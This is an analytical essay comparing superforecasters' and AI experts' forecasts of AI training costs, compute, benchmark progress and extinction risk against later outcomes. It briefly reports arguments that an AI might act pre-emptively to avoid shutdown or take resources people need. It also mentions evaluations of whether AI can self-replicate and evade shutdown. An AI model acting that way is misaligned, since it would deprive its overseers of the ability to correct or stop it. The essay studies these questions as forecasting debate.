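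One team cited a calculation by the research group AI Impacts that if spending kept growing as fast as it had in the mid-2010s, training runs would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's budget. This was a good reason to expect growth to slow. But spending had been doubling every few months, so growth could have slowed a great deal and still been much faster than a doubling every eight years.

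Other teams argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, so costs would level off or even fall. That assumes developers would stop wanting more compute once they could afford what they currently planned to build. Companies instead responded to cheaper compute by buying much more of it.

Data was another concern. DeepMind had recently shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them, and one team concluded that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than Chinchilla. One forecaster suspected that researchers had been spending money to show off. Teams also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, limits on how long a single training run can sensibly last, and a possible shift to modular systems trained in small pieces.

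The discussions seem to have made the experts' forecasts worse. In a comment on Cotra and Piper's *Language models surprised us* (2023), Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after the discussions, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. By the end, the two groups' forecasts for the most expensive training run in 2030 were between $100 million and $180 million. Finnveden thought even the experts' initial forecasts were too low.

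Daniel Kokotajlo took this as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. The experts could equally have deferred to people with better forecasting records, or found the arguments for low spending persuasive. Whatever the cause, discussion apparently moved the better-informed group away from the truth on this question.

### Kokotajlo's objections and Hadshar's answer

Hadshar wrote in a personal post that she found Cotra's forecasts more plausible on everything except algorithmic progress. Her mix of inputs gave a 53% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050.

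In the comments, Kokotajlo said he was baffled by the low spending forecasts. He wrote that even the most aggressive superforecasters expected a $70 million run in 2025 and only $140 million by 2032. He later corrected himself because he had extrapolated from Hadshar's doubling time, which was itself interpolated between 2024 and 2050. The actual forecasts for 2030 were $100 million at the median and $250 million at the 95th percentile.

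The correction shows that the superforecasters expected a few years of moderate growth, followed by a slowdown that the single doubling time hides. Going from $35 million to $100 million in six years means doubling about every four years. After 2030, their median forecast doubles only every 12 or 13 years.

Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, given that they dated from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and any solid information about GPT-4. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as compute.

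That investment also covered salaries and many experiments, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of one run. By Cotra's ratio, a $1 billion project would include a final run costing $100 million to $500 million. Kokotajlo's point still holds, because the money one company had committed by 2019 could have paid for a run around the top of the superforecasters' range for 2030.

His more basic objection was that the exercise left out the most important input. When he replaced Cotra's training requirements distribution with one he found reasonable and kept her other numbers, the median was around 2030. A more extreme distribution could push the median arbitrarily far into the future.

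Hadshar agreed that the distribution is more subjective and matters more than the other inputs, but answered that how much those inputs matter depends on which distribution you hold. They may make almost no difference for Kokotajlo, whereas for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution they move the median from 2050 to 2090. She is right about the arithmetic, but this also means that the 2090 date is informative only to people who already share Cotra's view of the requirements, and the superforecasters probably didn't.

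### How the forecasts compare with what happened

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the $35 million that superforecasters predicted for the largest training run by 2024.

Their forecast of hardware prices was wrong almost from the start. By 2023 Epoch put the best available performance at 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the median forecast for 2024 and well outside the 90% range. One team had noticed the likely reason during the tournament. Five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available. The superforecasters may do better on the long-run trend. Epoch's data showed performance per dollar doubling about every three years, between Cotra's 2.5 years and their 4.1 years.

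For more recent years, Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's data. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, for a combined yearly gain of nearly elevenfold. Cotra had assumed a combined gain of about 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and prices held up well, and most of her error came from assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%.

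The superforecasters' medians imply that compute grows about 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 1.5-fold, for a combined doubling each year. The comparison with measured growth is rough, because their rates apply from 2024 onward and the data mostly cover earlier years, but they were closer than Cotra on algorithms and much further off on compute. Astral Codex Ten also reports that a later version of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives a date of 2030 when the measured rates are used.

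Cost estimates for the newest models are less certain. Cotra and Piper wrote in August 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Pages linked to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) show $734 million for the most expensive run and 5×10²⁶ FLOP for the largest, though these may be crowd forecasts rather than settled results. The $734 million is for a single run, so by Cotra's ratio the whole project would cost $1.5 billion to $7 billion. Even if the run cost only a fifth of the $734 million, it would already exceed the superforecasters' median for 2030.

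The compute figure supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for cost and FLOP per dollar gives about 2×10²⁵ FLOP for 2024 and 2×10²⁶ for 2030. The part of Metaculus's compute question that is still open runs to the end of 2030 and has a median of 72 million petaFLOPS-days, or about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly thirty times what the superforecasters' medians imply for the same date.

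## How far timeline views explain risk estimates, and whose forecasts proved accurate

In the tournament's best-known result, superforecasters thought AI much less likely to wipe out humanity than AI specialists did. Different timelines could explain this, since people who expect advanced AI late have less reason to worry about it this century. Hadshar gives the median estimates in a companion post on AI risk.

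| AI causes, by the given year | Superforecasters | Domain (AI) experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

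The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about a sixth of the chance they gave an AI catastrophe, and the experts put it at a quarter of theirs. Both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, so they differed mainly over whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

The superforecasters still took AI seriously compared with other threats. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When FRI asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers should go, both groups gave AI the largest share.

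### What assuming AGI does to the risk

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction, but FRI's later survey did. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of only the people who took the survey, so it differs from the medians above.

| Median probability | Superforecasters (78) | Domain experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
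| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given 15% growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given 15% growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate and triples the experts'. To see how much of the disagreement comes from timelines, treat each group as one person and split the total risk in two:

total risk = P(AGI by 2070) × risk with AGI + P(no AGI by 2070) × risk without it

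The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance in the survey. Their answers therefore require 0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r, which makes r, the risk without AGI by 2070, about 0.11%. (This isn't the risk in a world that never gets AGI, because AGI could still arrive between 2071 and 2100.)

If the superforecasters had given AGI the domain experts' 20% and kept their other estimates, the total would be 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%. That would close less than 4% of the gap between 0.225% and 2%.

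The same calculation can start from the experts' answers, which imply a 1% risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070. Replacing their probability of AGI by 2070 with the superforecasters' 13% lowers their total risk estimate from 2% to 1.65%. Timelines appear more important in this version, but they still account for only a fifth of the gap between the two groups' estimates. Even if superforecasters were certain of AGI by 2070, they would put the risk at 1%, compared with the experts' 6%.

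The groups seem to have disagreed mostly about what AGI would do, even if the survey made their timelines look unusually similar. In the tournament, the experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. If the superforecasters adopted even that figure as their probability of AGI by 2070, their total risk estimate would reach only about 0.5%, a quarter of the experts' 2%.

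The teams' written arguments fit this reading. Sceptics said killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and humans would fight back and could use AI to improve their own security. Others replied that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need, and that it might need to succeed only once. Teams also disagreed about whether people would hand over critical systems because AI ran them more efficiently, or refuse because the danger was obvious.

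### Why the calculation is only rough

Multiplying a group's median probabilities can give a different result from the median of its members' own totals. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 10%, 20% and 90%, and the risk given AGI at 30%, 1% and 1%. If there is no risk without AGI, their total risk estimates are 3%, 0.2% and 0.9%, with a median of 0.9%. Multiplying the median chance of AGI by the median risk given AGI yields only 0.2%. Combining the survey's medians could mislead in the same way, and the medians for domain experts come from at most 23 people.

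A more specific problem is that the two questions were worded differently. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question assumed AGI by 2070 and was about human extinction, without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%. If they read the survey question literally, assuming AGI may have added nothing to their estimate, and the apparent quadrupling may come from counting other causes. Timelines would then explain even less. But most of them probably took it as a question about AI.

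When the forecast horizon moves from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' conditional risk estimate rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. This narrows the gap between the groups from sixfold to a little over twofold. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how long AI would take to become dangerous once AGI exists.

### Two camps that both expected powerful AI

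FRI examined this in a follow-up project in April and May 2023, in which 22 people spent eight weeks on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The results also bear on the blogger Scott Alexander's July 2023 suggestion that many XPT participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and hadn't had enough time to absorb them.

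Eleven participants were sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Members of the two groups met on video calls and had to summarise each other's views, which FRI found they could do well.

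Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, so very little of this small convergence came from the debate. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about opinion in general, but its persistence counts against the idea that the sceptics just hadn't heard the case for concern.

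Timelines explain little of this gap either, at least on the usual definition. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. If an AI catastrophe requires such a system, dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives the risk once the system exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

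The camps could share a forecast for 2100 but expect different arrival dates within the century, and a later arrival would leave less time for a disaster. FRI also asked about a later milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

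Some sceptics explained that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the milestone is ambiguous, because it might include people choosing to defer to AI advisers that serve them well. So the 405-year gap can't all come from disagreement about technical progress. Two people can expect human-level AI in the same decade and disagree by centuries about when it will take control.

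The two camps' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The set is broader than existential catastrophe, so the extra time explains only part of the agreement. Broadening the outcome without extending the deadline narrowed the gap much less. The median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

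Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would resolve the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were even weaker tests. Benchmark scores do little to decide between the two groups' starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, whereas the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

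### Who was right about the near term

Short-run forecasts can at least show who understood AI progress better. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made the first check in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The XPT had asked for benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, which weren't available yet, so he used newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the 2024 results. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. If the XPT forecasts had been well calibrated, all four chances should have been around 5%.

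He also suggested that the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva, a Google model. In July 2022 it had raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%, but the superforecasters' first-round forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%.

Actual results confirmed his ranking. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its study of the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results:

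| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The largest miss was on the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. The experts also thought all four results unlikely, but they gave them an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. For an event that happens, a forecast of 24.6% has a Brier score of 0.57 and a forecast of 9.7% has a score of 0.82, where lower is better.

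Four misses on AI are weaker evidence than four misses on unrelated subjects, because the same improvement in language models caused all four AI misses. They are consistent with the spending forecasts, though, where both groups' estimates were also far too low.

### How the groups could still be level overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

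This is compatible with the AI results because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, and each subject had different "domain experts". The climate experts expected too much progress, the opposite of the AI experts' mistake. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected slower technological change in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. The overall tie is therefore a poor reason to treat the two groups' AI forecasts as equally good.

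The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no surprises does well on both. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI results, however. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

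FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk estimates to trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the first few years' questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100, none of them statistically significant. This removes one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, that better forecasters are less worried, but it doesn't support the experts' high estimates either.

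The test was weak, however. Accuracy on hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI, and with so few resolved questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any correlation harder to detect. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a much larger gap than any between the tournament's own groups.

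Testing people only on AI questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Epoch AI scored 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI soon, on their forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Yet those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still think the scores reveal little about when AI will replace human workers.

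### Forecasts made since the tournament

Later forecasts have also been too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. FRI reported that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

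In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI, compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

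Specialists also made large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, reports a similar contrast in Steinhardt's experiment, where machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate benchmark progress. The LEAP answers on task length suggest that superforecasters have since caught up with experts on at least one measure, though both groups were too cautious.

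LEAP may eventually provide a better test of whom to believe, because its panellists answer many AI questions and disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it plans to identify who was most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

### Whether good reciprocal scorers deserve more trust

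The remaining argument for the lower risk estimates comes from reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. FRI used it on its long-run questions, and Hadshar reports that those who scored best were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of domain experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all domain experts.

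There is some evidence that people who score well this way also make more accurate short-range forecasts. If that holds over decades, the best available estimate of AI extinction risk would be well below 1%. The pattern within the expert group is the most interesting because it can't be due to superforecasters outscoring experts, though the top fifth of experts was only five people.

The main objection is that superforecasters may just know one another's views. They had higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Scores among the experts could be skewed in a similar way, since sceptical experts who assume that others think as they do will predict sceptical superforecasters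 better without knowing any more about AI.

The 2025 accuracy results further weaken the argument, which depends on reciprocal skill going with both real accuracy and low risk estimates. If both links were strong, the participants with the best short-run records should have given lower risk estimates than the rest, but FRI found no such pattern.
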